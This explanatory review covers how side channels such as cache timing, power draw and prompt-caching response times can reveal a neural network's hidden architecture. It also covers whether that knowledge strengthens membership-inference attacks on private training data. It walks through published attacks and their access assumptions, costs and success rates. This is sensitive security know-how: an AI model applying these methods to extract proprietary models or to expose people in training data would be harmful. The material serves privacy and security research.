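# Inferring a Neural Network's Architecture from Side Channels, and What That Adds to Membership Inference

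## Background: architectures, side channels and membership inference

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most when the data describe people, such as hospital patients or bank customers. An outsider who attempts it usually has black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its architecture, which the company running the model often keeps secret. Since 2018, however, researchers have worked out the hidden architectures of neural networks from traces that the computation leaves in the hardware, such as its timing or memory use. This raises the question of whether a hidden architecture protects the people in the training data, and what happens when it is no longer hidden.

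### Architecture and weights

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units called neurons. For example, a toy network might read four measurements from a patient (age, temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar) and output the probabilities that the patient does and does not have a certain disease. It has one layer of two neurons between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron multiplies each measurement by a separate number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, called the activation function. Each output then does much the same with the two neurons' results. Leaving aside some small constants, the network has 4 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 12 multipliers, called weights. A training algorithm sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on a set of labelled examples.

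The designer chooses a network's architecture before training starts. Adding a third neuron to the toy network's middle layer would give it 18 weights instead of 12, and so a different architecture, whatever values the weights took. *Cache Telepathy*, by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, defines the architecture as the number and types of layers, the connections between them, the size of each layer and the activation functions. If two hospitals train the toy network on different patients, they get the same architecture with different values for its 12 weights, so the architecture alone reveals almost nothing about any patient. Any information a model leaks about its training data is in the weights, and an outsider with black-box access can get at it only through the outputs. Knowing the architecture can therefore help that outsider only indirectly.

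Companies have commercial reasons to hide a network's architecture. It largely determines how accurate and fast the network is, and finding a good one is expensive, since training and checking a single candidate can take hours or days. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that cloud providers want to keep both architecture and weights confidential, and that stealing a model is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Secrecy is common among the largest developers. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes architecture. However, many smaller deployed models use architectures that anyone can look up.

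### Caches and side channels

A processor works much faster than main memory can supply data, so it keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip itself. Data in the cache arrives almost at once because it travels a short distance and the cache uses faster circuits. Other data has to come from main memory, which can take tens or hundreds of times longer, and the processor then puts a copy in the cache in case the program needs it again. Reading from main memory also uses more energy. For chips of the time, *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) puts the energy needed to read one 32-bit number at 5 picojoules from cache and 640 from main memory.

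The cache is small, so new items push out old ones. Programs running on the same chip often share part of it, so one program's activity changes how quickly another gets its own data. The operating system stops a program from reading another program's memory, but it does not stop the program from timing its own reads. From those times, the program's owner can tell when the other program used a particular memory location, though not directly what data was there. This is a side channel, meaning that information leaks from how a computation runs rather than from its output. Power draw and radio emissions can leak information in the same way. In 1943, before there was a computer industry, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed spikes on an oscilloscope that matched the secret text passing through an encrypting teletype.

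Two cache techniques recur throughout the literature. In Flush+Reload, the attacker clears from the cache a piece of memory shared with the victim's program, waits, and then times a read of it. A fast read means that the victim used that memory in the meantime. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and then times a second read of that data. A slow read means that the victim used that part of the cache and pushed some of the data out. Yan and colleagues consider Prime+Probe more practical in a cloud, since most providers have switched off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload requires.

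Side channels can reveal a neural network's architecture because running a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, whose sizes depend on the sizes of the layers. The toy network's first layer has a four-by-two grid of weights. With a third neuron, the grid would be four by three, and the processor would access memory in a different pattern. By watching such patterns, Yan and colleagues cut the candidate architectures for one well-known image classifier from more than five trillion to 16.

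### Membership inference

Genetics researchers showed that published statistics about a pool of DNA could reveal whether a given person was in the pool. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) later brought this problem, called membership inference, to machine learning. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker receives the record with its correct label, queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member. An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time.

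The standard example of harm from membership inference comes from Shokri and colleagues. Suppose that researchers train a model on the clinical records of people with a certain disease, perhaps to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who establishes that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has the disease. The attacker must already have the record, or most of it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, a 2025 study of models that learn from health records, makes this point and adds that detecting membership does not on its own show a privacy risk, especially where the data carry no names. The attacker gains the context of the record, for example that a person whose check-up results they already hold was in an HIV cohort.

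In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that membership inference poses much of a threat in practice. They argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, a matching record might belong to somebody else, so a person can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data do cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument is strong when an attacker wants to fill in a missing detail, such as a salary, but weaker when every member shares the sensitive fact, such as a disease. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in an addiction programme's data, for example, can violate privacy. In such cases, the remaining dispute is about how reliable the attacks are.

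Membership inference attacks work because models behave differently on the data that trained them. A classifier assigns each input a confidence vector, the list of probabilities for the possible classes. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and 0.60 gives 0.51. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, and lowers it on other examples only to the extent that they have something in common with the training data. Members, the examples in the training set, therefore tend to have lower losses. The difference is greatest in a model that overfits, meaning that it does much better on its training data than on new data, but Shokri and colleagues found that overfitting was not the only cause. Neural networks can also memorize individual examples. Researchers have trained them to fit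 completely random labels, which have no general pattern to learn, and some theoretical work suggests that the most accurate models have to memorize a little. A model might well memorize a patient with a very unusual combination of symptoms, since training may have no way to reduce that patient's loss except to adjust some weights to that one case.

The simplest attack classifies a record as a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. It requires no knowledge of the architecture. But some records are easy for the model, such as a textbook case of the disease, and get a low loss whether or not they were in the training data. To judge what loss is normal for a member, the attacker needs records whose membership is known, and the target's owner will not supply them.

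Shadow models give the attacker labelled examples of members and non-members. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 patient records similar to the target's. They train their own model on 5,000 of them, then run all 10,000 through it. This produces 10,000 confidence vectors, each labelled as a member's or a non-member's. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell the two apart and applies it to the target's outputs. Shokri and colleagues did this with many shadow models and a separate attack classifier for each class, and reached over 70% accuracy against a model trained on hospital discharge records from Texas. Carlini and colleagues use shadow models to account for some records being easier to predict than others. For each record, they collect the losses from shadow models trained with it and without it, fit a bell curve to each group, and check which curve better matches the target's loss.

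A hidden architecture could hinder the attacker here, because a shadow model is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the target. Shokri and colleagues assumed that the attacker either knows the target's architecture and training algorithm or can use the same commercial training service. Experiments are needed to show how much a close match helps, and they ran their own tests on Amazon's and Google's services without knowing the architecture.

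### Pruning, quantization and weight clustering

Companies often deploy a compressed copy of the network they trained. Phones and other small devices have little memory, and large networks contain much redundancy. Han and colleagues compressed AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, from 240 megabytes to 6.9 with no loss of accuracy. An attacker who wants a shadow model that closely matches the compressed network may want to compress the shadow model in the same way, so some papers on membership inference assume that the attacker knows the compression settings (method and degree) as well as the architecture. *CompLeak*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, studies the three methods that common software tools support. Here is what each does to the eight weights in the first layer of the toy network.

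| | Weights into neuron 1 | Weights into neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.270, 0.014, −0.604, 0.897 | −0.018, 1.234, −0.596, 0.903 |
| Pruned | 1.270, 0, −0.604, 0.897 | 0, 1.234, −0.596, 0.903 |
| Quantized | 127, 1, −60, 90 | −2, 123, −60, 90 |
| Clustered | 1.252, −0.002, −0.600, 0.900 | −0.002, 1.252, −0.600, 0.900 |

Pruning sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, because they are assumed to contribute least. Here two of the eight weights are now zero, a sparsity of 25%. Li and colleagues test sparsities up to 90%. Engineers then usually train the remaining weights a little more, often on the original training data, to recover lost accuracy. A variant, structured pruning, removes whole groups of weights, which also changes the network's shape.

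Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, most often as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127 instead of a 32-bit floating-point number. In the table, each integer counts hundredths, so 0.897 is stored as 90 and read back as 0.90. The eight weights take 64 bits instead of 256, plus the space needed to store the scale.

Weight clustering groups similar weights and replaces every weight in a group with the group's average. The file then needs only the averages and a short label for each weight giving its group. Eight 32-bit weights in four groups take 144 bits this way, instead of 256. The saving grows with the size of the matrix, and for 16 weights in four groups, Han and colleagues calculate a reduction of 3.2 times. They called this step "trained quantization", which can confuse readers of later papers, where quantization usually means lower precision alone. Abouelseoud and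 Kachatkou (2020) note in *TensorFlow Model Optimization Toolkit Weight Clustering API* that even if the file still lists every weight in full, the repeated values let ordinary compression programs such as zip shrink it further.

### Measuring an attack

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker flags those above a threshold as members. Researchers summarize the results in three main ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members correctly flagged and the share of non-members correctly left unflagged, at a single threshold. AUC, the area under a curve that covers every threshold, equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. The true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, or TPR at 0.1% FPR, is the share of members flagged when the threshold is high enough that only one non-member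 in a thousand is flagged. Guessing gives 0.1% on this measure.

Carlini and colleagues explain why the two averages can mislead. An attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has the same balanced accuracy as an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, yet only the first is useful for exposing real people. In their experiments, the simple loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60% against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was zero. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack was surest were members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at ruling out membership, correctly labelling all of the 1% with the highest losses as non-members. Li and colleagues report two attacks on one network with similar balanced accuracies, 59.6% and 59.3%, but TPRs at 0.1% FPR of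 0.1% and 1.6%.

False alarms matter so much because non-members usually outnumber members. Suppose 10,000 of a region's 100,000 patients are in a training set. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 60%, but it correctly flags 6,000 people and wrongly flags 36,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only 90. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds a legal reason for using this measure, which is that it fits the test in EU data-protection law of what an attacker is "reasonably likely" to manage.

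Interpreting even this figure requires knowing the share of members in the population. The strongest attack that Li and colleagues ran on the uncompressed form of that network had a TPR of 3.4% at 0.1% FPR. In the region above, it would flag 340 members and 90 non-members, so about 79% of the patients it flagged would be members. Jebreel and colleagues require at least 95% before they call an attack reliable, which at this FPR would take a TPR of about 17%. If only 100 of the 100,000 patients were members, the same attack would correctly flag three or four of them and wrongly flag about 100 others.

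## The argument linking the two attacks, and the access it assumes

An attacker who trains shadow models wants them to have the target's architecture, which the target's owner may keep secret. Side-channel research seems to offer a way to get it. The argument that connects the two kinds of attack has four premises:

1. The attacker can observe traces that the target leaves in the hardware that runs it.
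2. These traces fix the target's architecture, exactly or down to a short list of candidates.
3. An attacker who knows the architecture and the compression settings can train shadow models that behave more like the target.
4. Shadow models that behave more like the target make membership inference more accurate.

If all four are true, keeping the architecture secret does little to protect the people in the training data. But all four must be true for the same attacker and the same model. Suppose a hospital offers a diagnostic model on its website. A researcher might work out the architecture of a similar model from the cache of a computer in her own laboratory, but that doesn't help a stranger who can only send queries to the website.

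In 2020, Yan and colleagues argued that membership inference requires knowledge of the architecture, and that an attacker who lacks it can use their cache attack as "an essential initial step". They reasoned that otherwise the attacker must train shadow models for many candidate architectures and somehow combine the conflicting results. This takes more computing power, and candidates very unlike the target will probably give wrong answers and lower the accuracy. If a side channel narrows the list to a few candidates that closely resemble the target, their results should mostly agree.

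This is plausible, but Yan and colleagues support it only with reasoning. They count their attack as a success if it yields a reasonable number of candidate architectures that match the target or come very close, which does not directly measure membership inference. "Requires" is also too strong, because Shokri and colleagues attacked commercial services without knowing the architecture, and an attacker who just sets a threshold on the loss trains no shadow models.

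*CompLeak*, the 2026 study of compressed models, relies on this argument and states it in one sentence. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture, because side channels allow the architecture to be "stolen in a black-box manner". They cite *Cache Telepathy* and *DeepTheft*, a 2024 paper that infers architectures from a processor's power use and shares two authors with *CompLeak*. They also assume that the attacker knows the compression settings, because providers often publish them. For example, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts 32-bit and 8-bit versions of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. TCL Research Europe also offers versions of ResNet50-D there with 25%, 37% or 56% of the network pruned.

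In both of these examples, the architecture is clear from the model's name. A company that hides its architecture may well hide its compression settings too, so the attacker would need another way to learn them. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a security researcher at Binghamton University, predicts on the blog Computer Architecture Today that sparsity and numerical precision will become easier to detect through side channels as hardware makers add special routines for compressed models.

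A provider that uses *CompLeak* to audit its own model knows the architecture and the settings, so the assumption matters only when the results are meant to show what an outsider could do.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

So far, "black-box" has meant that an attacker sees only the model's outputs. The term can also mean that the attacker cannot touch the machine that hosts the model or run a program on it. The two restrictions often go together. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, describes the usual commercial service as one that lets customers send inputs and receive outputs without revealing the architecture. Most of those customers have no access to the machine either.

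Cache attacks are black-box only in the first sense. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker can only query the model but has a program running on the same processor chip as the victim's. They also assume that the attacker can analyse the software libraries the victim uses, which is reasonable because most developers use the same few.

Some other side-channel attacks require more access. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which presents another cache attack, contrasts it with an attack on a chip's memory traffic that requires physical access to the hardware. A cache attacker can work remotely if they can get a program onto the machine running the network. Li and colleagues' claim that an attacker can steal an architecture "in a black-box manner" could mislead readers, because an ordinary customer using the network over the internet cannot see the cache or the power meter.

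### Who can observe the hardware

Whether the attacker can observe hardware traces depends on their access to the machine. A remote customer cannot carry out a cache attack. A tenant on the same processor, someone who holds the device, and the operator of a machine with a trusted execution environment can all extract the architecture, with varying difficulty. Extraction is unnecessary if the architecture is public.

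Someone who uses a model over the internet can observe only one hardware trace, the response time, which can reveal a little. Language model providers often store their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second response comes faster. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared these stores between users.

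The timing also gave evidence that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, is a decoder-only Transformer. OpenAI had not made this public. A provider can reuse its work on an opening shared by two texts only if the processing of each word doesn't depend on later words, as in a decoder-only network. This identifies the general type of network, but not the number or size of its layers.

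Cloud companies divide a physical machine among several customers, called tenants. Yan and colleagues assumed, but did not show, that an attacker could be a tenant on the same processor as the victim. In support, they pointed out that companies run models on shared clouds and that some services let customers upload their own code.

Later work makes the assumption more credible. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) got their code to run on the same machine as a different account's in Azure Functions, a Microsoft service that runs small programs on demand. They needed only to upload and run programs, which any customer can do.

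Sharing a machine with the victim does not guarantee a usable signal, because other tenants' activity adds noise to the cache. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, showed that an attacker can overcome this noise on Google Cloud Run. Once they shared a machine with the victim, they needed 19 seconds on average to recover a median of 81% of the targeted secret bits. The victim was a digital-signature program with a known weakness, so the experiment shows that the attack works in a real cloud, but not that it would clearly reveal a network's architecture. Researchers have shown the parts of the combined attack separately, on different systems, and none of these experiments combines them against a neural network in a commercial cloud.

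Providers can also limit side channels. Amazon's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that customers of EC2, its main cloud computing service, never use the same processor core at the same time and never share memory pages, which rules out Flush+Reload between them. With one exception, they also don't share the two levels of cache closest to each core. But some sizes of virtual machine do share parts of the last-level cache, a larger cache that serves many cores. Zhao and colleagues exploited this kind of cache on Google's service.

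A customer can avoid sharing hardware by renting a whole physical machine. Shao and colleagues put the cheapest at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, over ten times the cost of running the same work on an on-demand service. A small clinic's model is therefore more likely to share a machine than a model that fills several servers. Yan and colleagues also attacked only general-purpose processors, which were then the usual choice for running trained models. Many models now run on graphics processors, and Rakin expects each new generation to require new attack techniques.

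Someone holding a phone or smart camera can measure its power use or radiation, or watch the traffic between its processor and memory. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) explains why these observations can reveal a network's architecture. Developers build networks from the standard operations in a few popular frameworks, and the same software always translates these operations into hardware activity in much the same way. An attacker with the same software can therefore learn which pattern of activity goes with which kind of layer.

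Often the attacker does not need a side channel to learn the architecture. An app that runs a model on the phone has to include the model, and unless the developer has encrypted the file, the attacker can read both the architecture and the weights from it. This matters particularly for compressed models, since many of them run on small devices. But an attacker who can read the weights no longer has black-box access in either sense, and has more access than the four premises describe.

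The attacker may operate a machine with a trusted execution environment, which is meant to stop the operator from reading the memory by keeping it encrypted. The operator of an ordinary machine can read everything in its memory, including the weights, and so doesn't need side channels. A hospital might use a trusted execution environment to run its model in a cloud without having to trust the cloud company.

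However, *SNPeek* (2025), a study of AMD's version, reports that Intel, AMD and ARM all explicitly exclude leaks through the cache and page tables from what their products protect against. Page tables record where each program's data sits in memory. An operator who controls the whole machine can watch both the cache and the page tables.

AMD replies in its security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) that the study's techniques were already known, documented and out of scope. It says that its newer processors address some of the leaks, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. This advice is hard to follow when the secret is a network's shape, because the shape determines how much memory the program must read.

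An operator may be able to recover a network's weights as well as its architecture. Most software side-channel attacks have recovered only architectures, but *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers weights from a network inside SGX, an Intel trusted execution environment. Rakin doubts that this kind of attack will scale, and writes that no existing side channel can predictably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters.

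Extraction adds nothing if the developer has already named the architecture. If the developer has not, the architecture may still be a known one, since Rakin notes that most practical applications use some version of a network from an existing pool. The four image classifiers in Li and colleagues' main experiments and the networks that Yan and colleagues attacked are all well-known designs.

This weakens the case that side channels are essential. Yan and colleagues reduced a search space of more than five trillion architectures to 16, but that space includes every combination of layer settings they considered possible, and hardly anyone would build most of these. If a hospital probably chose one of a dozen standard networks, an attacker could train shadow models for all twelve. A side channel would still save the attacker some work by showing which one the hospital chose. It would matter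 much more for a network that a company designed itself and kept secret.

### Learning an architecture without hardware traces

An attacker can also learn an architecture without observing any hardware, in which case only the argument's last two premises matter. The simplest source is the developer. Many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and often names its architecture. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists requirements of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must also give "the architecture and number of parameters" to companies that build those models into their own products. This requirement does not make the information public or cover a hospital's specialised classifier.

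An attacker can also infer architecture from the model's own outputs. The method in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) trains a model on a collection of networks with known properties to predict those properties from the networks' answers to a series of queries. It could predict the family of an image classifier's architecture with high accuracy. In some tests it also predicted details of how the target had been trained, even when the target returned only a single label for each input. The family doesn't specify the full architecture, but it might be enough for an attacker who is choosing from a list of standard designs.

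Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, instead obtained an exact number for the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers a language model passes from one layer to the next. The toy network from the previous section illustrates the principle. If it had fifty possible diagnoses instead of two, its middle layer would still pass on only two numbers, so the fifty raw scores could vary in only two independent ways, and someone with enough outputs could count them. For under $20, the researchers recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and confirmed hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. The hidden dimension is only one part of an architecture, and knowing it leaves the number of layers unknown.

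A third source is synthetic data. Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a small artificial one, so that a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on the original. Some data owners might publish the small dataset, believing it protects privacy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, found that it can reveal the architecture of the network used to make it.

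They distilled datasets with 20 combinations of five algorithms and four architectures, trained new models on the results, and recorded how the loss fell during training. They then trained a classifier to identify the combination from the loss curve. It was right more than 75% of the time in most tests, compared with 5% for random guessing. The attacker needs no access to the original model or to the machine that ran it.

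Chen and colleagues argue that the attacker can then train a close copy of the hidden model and use it for membership inference. Their membership results were strong, but they do not show that knowing the architecture helped, because every copy was a ResNet18 network, whichever architecture the data owner had used. With the largest datasets from one of the algorithms, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 94% when the owner had also used ResNet18, and 93% for each of the other three architectures.

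## What cache activity reveals about an architecture

The argument's second premise, that hardware traces are enough to determine a network's architecture, rests partly on *Cache Telepathy*, the cache attack by Yan and colleagues. Later cache attacks by other researchers differ in how much access and prior knowledge they need, and in how much of the architecture they recover.

### How block counts reveal layer sizes

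The link between layers and matrix sizes is simplest in a fully connected network, such as the toy network, where every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. Such a network performs one matrix multiplication per layer, so the number of multiplications gives the number of layers. The number of neurons in a layer equals the number of rows in that layer's weight matrix. The toy network performs two multiplications. Its first weight matrix has four rows, one for each measurement, and its second has two, one for each neuron in the middle layer. Anyone who learns the matrix sizes knows the network's shape without seeing any weights.

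The cache reveals the sizes because of how software multiplies large matrices. A large matrix does not fit in the cache, so a program that worked straight through it would keep pushing out data it was about to need again and would spend much of its time waiting for main memory. Matrix multiplication libraries therefore cut each matrix into blocks that fit in the cache, and finish one block before fetching the next. The block size depends on the library and the processor, not on the network, and anyone can look it up if the library is open source.

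A library that processes matrices in blocks needs more blocks for a bigger matrix. If it handled 300 rows at a time, for example, a matrix with 900 rows would take three blocks and one with 1,500 rows would take five. The library's cache use repeats a pattern with each block, so an attacker running a program on the same chip can count the blocks and infer the size of the matrix.

The count gives the size only to the nearest block. Yan and colleagues narrowed it by comparing how long the victim spent on full blocks and on the smaller ones at the end. This fails for some dimensions when the matrix is less than about two blocks long, and the attacker then learns only a range. The matrices in the toy network are far smaller than one block, so this attack could not show whether its middle layer had two neurons or three. In larger networks, the output of each layer has to fit the input of the next,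 and often only one size within the range does.

### From trillions of candidates to 16

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on a Dell desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor. The attacker's program and the victim's network ran under the same operating system but on different cores, so they shared only the last-level cache. The targets were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two well-known convolutional networks that classify images. The layers of a convolutional network slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, which carry one layer's output past the next few layers.

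To measure the attack's success, the researchers counted the architectures an attacker would have to consider without it. They allowed each convolutional layer 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 possible filter sizes, which makes 352 combinations. They treated VGG-16 as five distinct layers and repeats of them, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², possible architectures. For ResNet-50 they also counted the ways of connecting the layers, which brought the total to about 6 × 10⁴⁶.

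Both figures assume that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. A 2018 preprint by Yan and colleagues gives a much higher starting figure for VGG-16, over 10³⁵, because it counts all 16 layers separately. Some papers quote that figure, but the published one is more conservative.

The reduction is easier to judge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list of candidates. Sixteen candidates amount to four bits of uncertainty, since four such questions would identify the right one. The table gives the results for two libraries, the open-source OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL.

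| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² (42 bits) | 6 × 10⁴⁶ (155 bits) |
| OpenBLAS, either cache technique | 16 (4 bits) | 512 (9 bits) |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 (6 bits) | 6,144 (13 bits) |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 (11 bits) | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ (52 bits) |

Against OpenBLAS, the attack removed 38 of the 42 bits of uncertainty about VGG-16's architecture and 146 of the 155 for ResNet-50. It did worse against MKL, which uses a different method for small matrices, and ResNet-50 has many small matrices. With Prime+Probe against MKL, 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates remained for ResNet-50, far too many to try. Most of that uncertainty came from one of the network's four modules, and without it 41,472 candidates would have remained. An attacker in a cloud might well face this combination of MKL and Prime+Probe, since Flush+Reload is rarely possible there.

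Even the best results leave some uncertainty. A network usually shrinks the image between layers, either by merging neighbouring values (pooling) or by moving the filter in larger steps (striding). Both produce matrices of the same size, so the attacker cannot tell which was used. Two possibilities at each of the four boundaries between VGG-16's five distinct layers would account for all 16 candidates.

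In ResNet-50's last two modules, the matrices are so small that the extra time a shortcut takes was not detected, so several possible sets of connections remained. The attack can distinguish ReLU, the usual activation function in such networks, from a group that includes sigmoid and tanh, but it does not reveal any weights.

Training even a short list of candidate architectures costs money. Yan and colleagues assume that training one network takes two days on a graphics processor that costs about $3 an hour. Training all 16 candidates for VGG-16 would cost about $2,000, and all 512 for ResNet-50 about $74,000. The 6,144 candidates that remained with MKL would cost more than $884,000. These figures cover one model per candidate, but membership inference with shadow models often involves training many models of the same architecture.

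Measuring the attack in bits may also overstate its usefulness, because the calculation treats every candidate architecture as equally likely. An attacker choosing among only a dozen standard networks starts with 3.6 bits of uncertainty rather than 42.

Yan and colleagues did not test their attack on a secret design, where it would help most. Their method also assumes that the number of filters in each layer is a multiple of 64, as it is in both networks they targeted. That might not be true of a company's own design, or of a standard network after structured pruning, which can remove any number of filters from a layer.

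### Watching calls to shared software

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* describes DeepRecon, an attack that tracks calls to the victim's machine-learning framework rather than measuring matrices. Frameworks such as TensorFlow have ready-made functions for each kind of layer. If the attacker and the victim share one copy of the framework in memory, the attacker can use Flush+Reload to see when the victim's program calls each function. The order of the calls gives the order of the layers.

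The attacker can wait for somebody else to use the model and does not need to query it. In the researchers' example, an attacker wants to get malware past an antivirus program that contains a neural network. The attacker persuades the victim to install a browser extension, which monitors the cache while the antivirus program runs.

DeepRecon needed to observe only one use of a network to estimate eight of its features, such as the numbers of convolutional and pooling layers. For VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the counts were off by an average of 1.1 out of a total of 62. For ResNet-50, they were off by 2.3 out of 173. The errors followed no pattern, and the researchers attributed them to noise from other programs and occasional badly timed measurements.

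To test whether these counts are enough to identify a network, they recorded 50 runs of each of 13 convolutional networks and trained simple classifiers on the counts. The best classifier made no mistakes, and average accuracy across repeated tests was 90%. When the classifiers had to name only the family, such as ResNet or MobileNet, the average rose to 99%. For an attacker who expects a standard network, this crude attack is therefore nearly as good as one that measures every layer.

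The attack does not recover the sizes of the layers. This hardly matters for a standard network, because anyone who knows its name can look them up, but it leaves much of a new design unknown. The researchers also could not recover the network's inputs or weights by watching which code ran, because the framework goes through the same steps whatever numbers it is multiplying.

In *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier cache attacks could recover only variants of well-known networks, and they designed an attack to recover new architectures. It records which functions the victim calls and how long each operation takes. Larger layers take longer, so an attacker who has timed layers of many sizes on similar hardware can estimate the sizes of the victim's layers. The attack then lists the ways the observed operations could connect and discards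 those that don't fit the estimated sizes.

The attack was tested on two networks. MalConv is a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of a program. The attack produced 20 possible ways to connect its operations and eliminated all but the correct one. ProxylessNAS-CPU is an image classifier found by an automated search for networks that run fast on ordinary processors. The attack began with 180,224 candidates for it, or about 17 bits of uncertainty about the connections alone, and again ended with one.

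Both reconstructions matched the sizes and connections of the originals with 0% error. Reconstructing ProxylessNAS-CPU took 12 CPU hours, compared with the 40,000 GPU hours that Hong and colleagues report for an automated search from scratch.

Two exact reconstructions are good evidence that the method can work on designs the attacker has never seen, but the attacker in these experiments had the considerable advantages of sharing memory with the victim, using the same version of the same framework and being able to time layers on the same type of hardware.

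The attack on ProxylessNAS-CPU also relied on knowing which kinds of layer the automated search could choose from and that it arranged them in repeating blocks of at most nine operations. Hong and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because an attacker can see the layers and their repetition in the trace. But a company that keeps its design secret might use a search with unusual rules, and the experiments do not show how well the attack would work in that case. The attack on MalConv, a much smaller network, did not need this knowledge.

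### Sharing nothing but the cache

GANRED, a 2020 attack by Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava (University of Maryland, *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award*), doesn't require the attacker and victim to share memory. The attacker builds a network and keeps changing it until its cache activity matches the victim's. The attack reconstructed the exact structure of AlexNet and three versions of VGG, all simple chains of layers without shortcuts.

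Another obstacle is that companies can compile a network into a standalone program for a particular processor instead of running it inside a framework. An attacker then has no shared framework to watch and no standard library with a known block size. In *DeepCache* (2024), Liu, Yuan and colleagues reviewed the existing side-channel attacks and concluded that none would work on such programs. They mention that Amazon and Meta compile networks for Intel processors, and that PyTorch, a popular framework, began using compilation in version 2.0.

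However, Liu and colleagues found that compilers leave traces of their own. A compiler speeds up the program by arranging each layer's work to suit the cache, which gives different layers recognizably different patterns. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of this research, treats these patterns as the source of the leak. Liu and colleagues trained a system to recognize them using Prime+Probe. In many complex cases, it identified the types and sizes of layers with over 80% accuracy.

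The attack did not target the connections directly, but knowing the layers cut the number of possible arrangements from about ten million to under a hundred. An error rate of up to 20% is high for an attacker who wants an exact copy, but it may be low enough for one who only has to recognize a standard network.

The most recent of these attacks concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which are designed to let one party convince another that it did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about the computation. A company could use one to prove to customers that it ran the model they paid for, while keeping the model secret.

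But to make the proof, the company's software has to work through the network layer by layer, and how it uses memory depends on the size of each layer. The proof itself reveals nothing, but a program on the same processor can watch the cache while the proof is being made. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is enough to recover most of an architecture.

They attacked EZKL and TeleSparse, two open-source systems for producing such proofs, on a desktop computer. The hidden networks were VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They made 30 attempts on each of the four combinations of system and network, observing a single proof each time. On average, the attack correctly identified 98.6% of the operations and 93.2% of their settings, such as the number and size of the filters. In 50 of the 60 attempts on ResNet-18, it recovered every operation and every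 connection, including the shortcuts.

The last figure does not measure whether the settings are right. By the researchers' count, ResNet-18 has 147 settings, and the attack got 94.1% of them right on EZKL and 90.4% on TeleSparse. A typical reconstruction therefore had about nine wrong settings on EZKL and 14 on TeleSparse.

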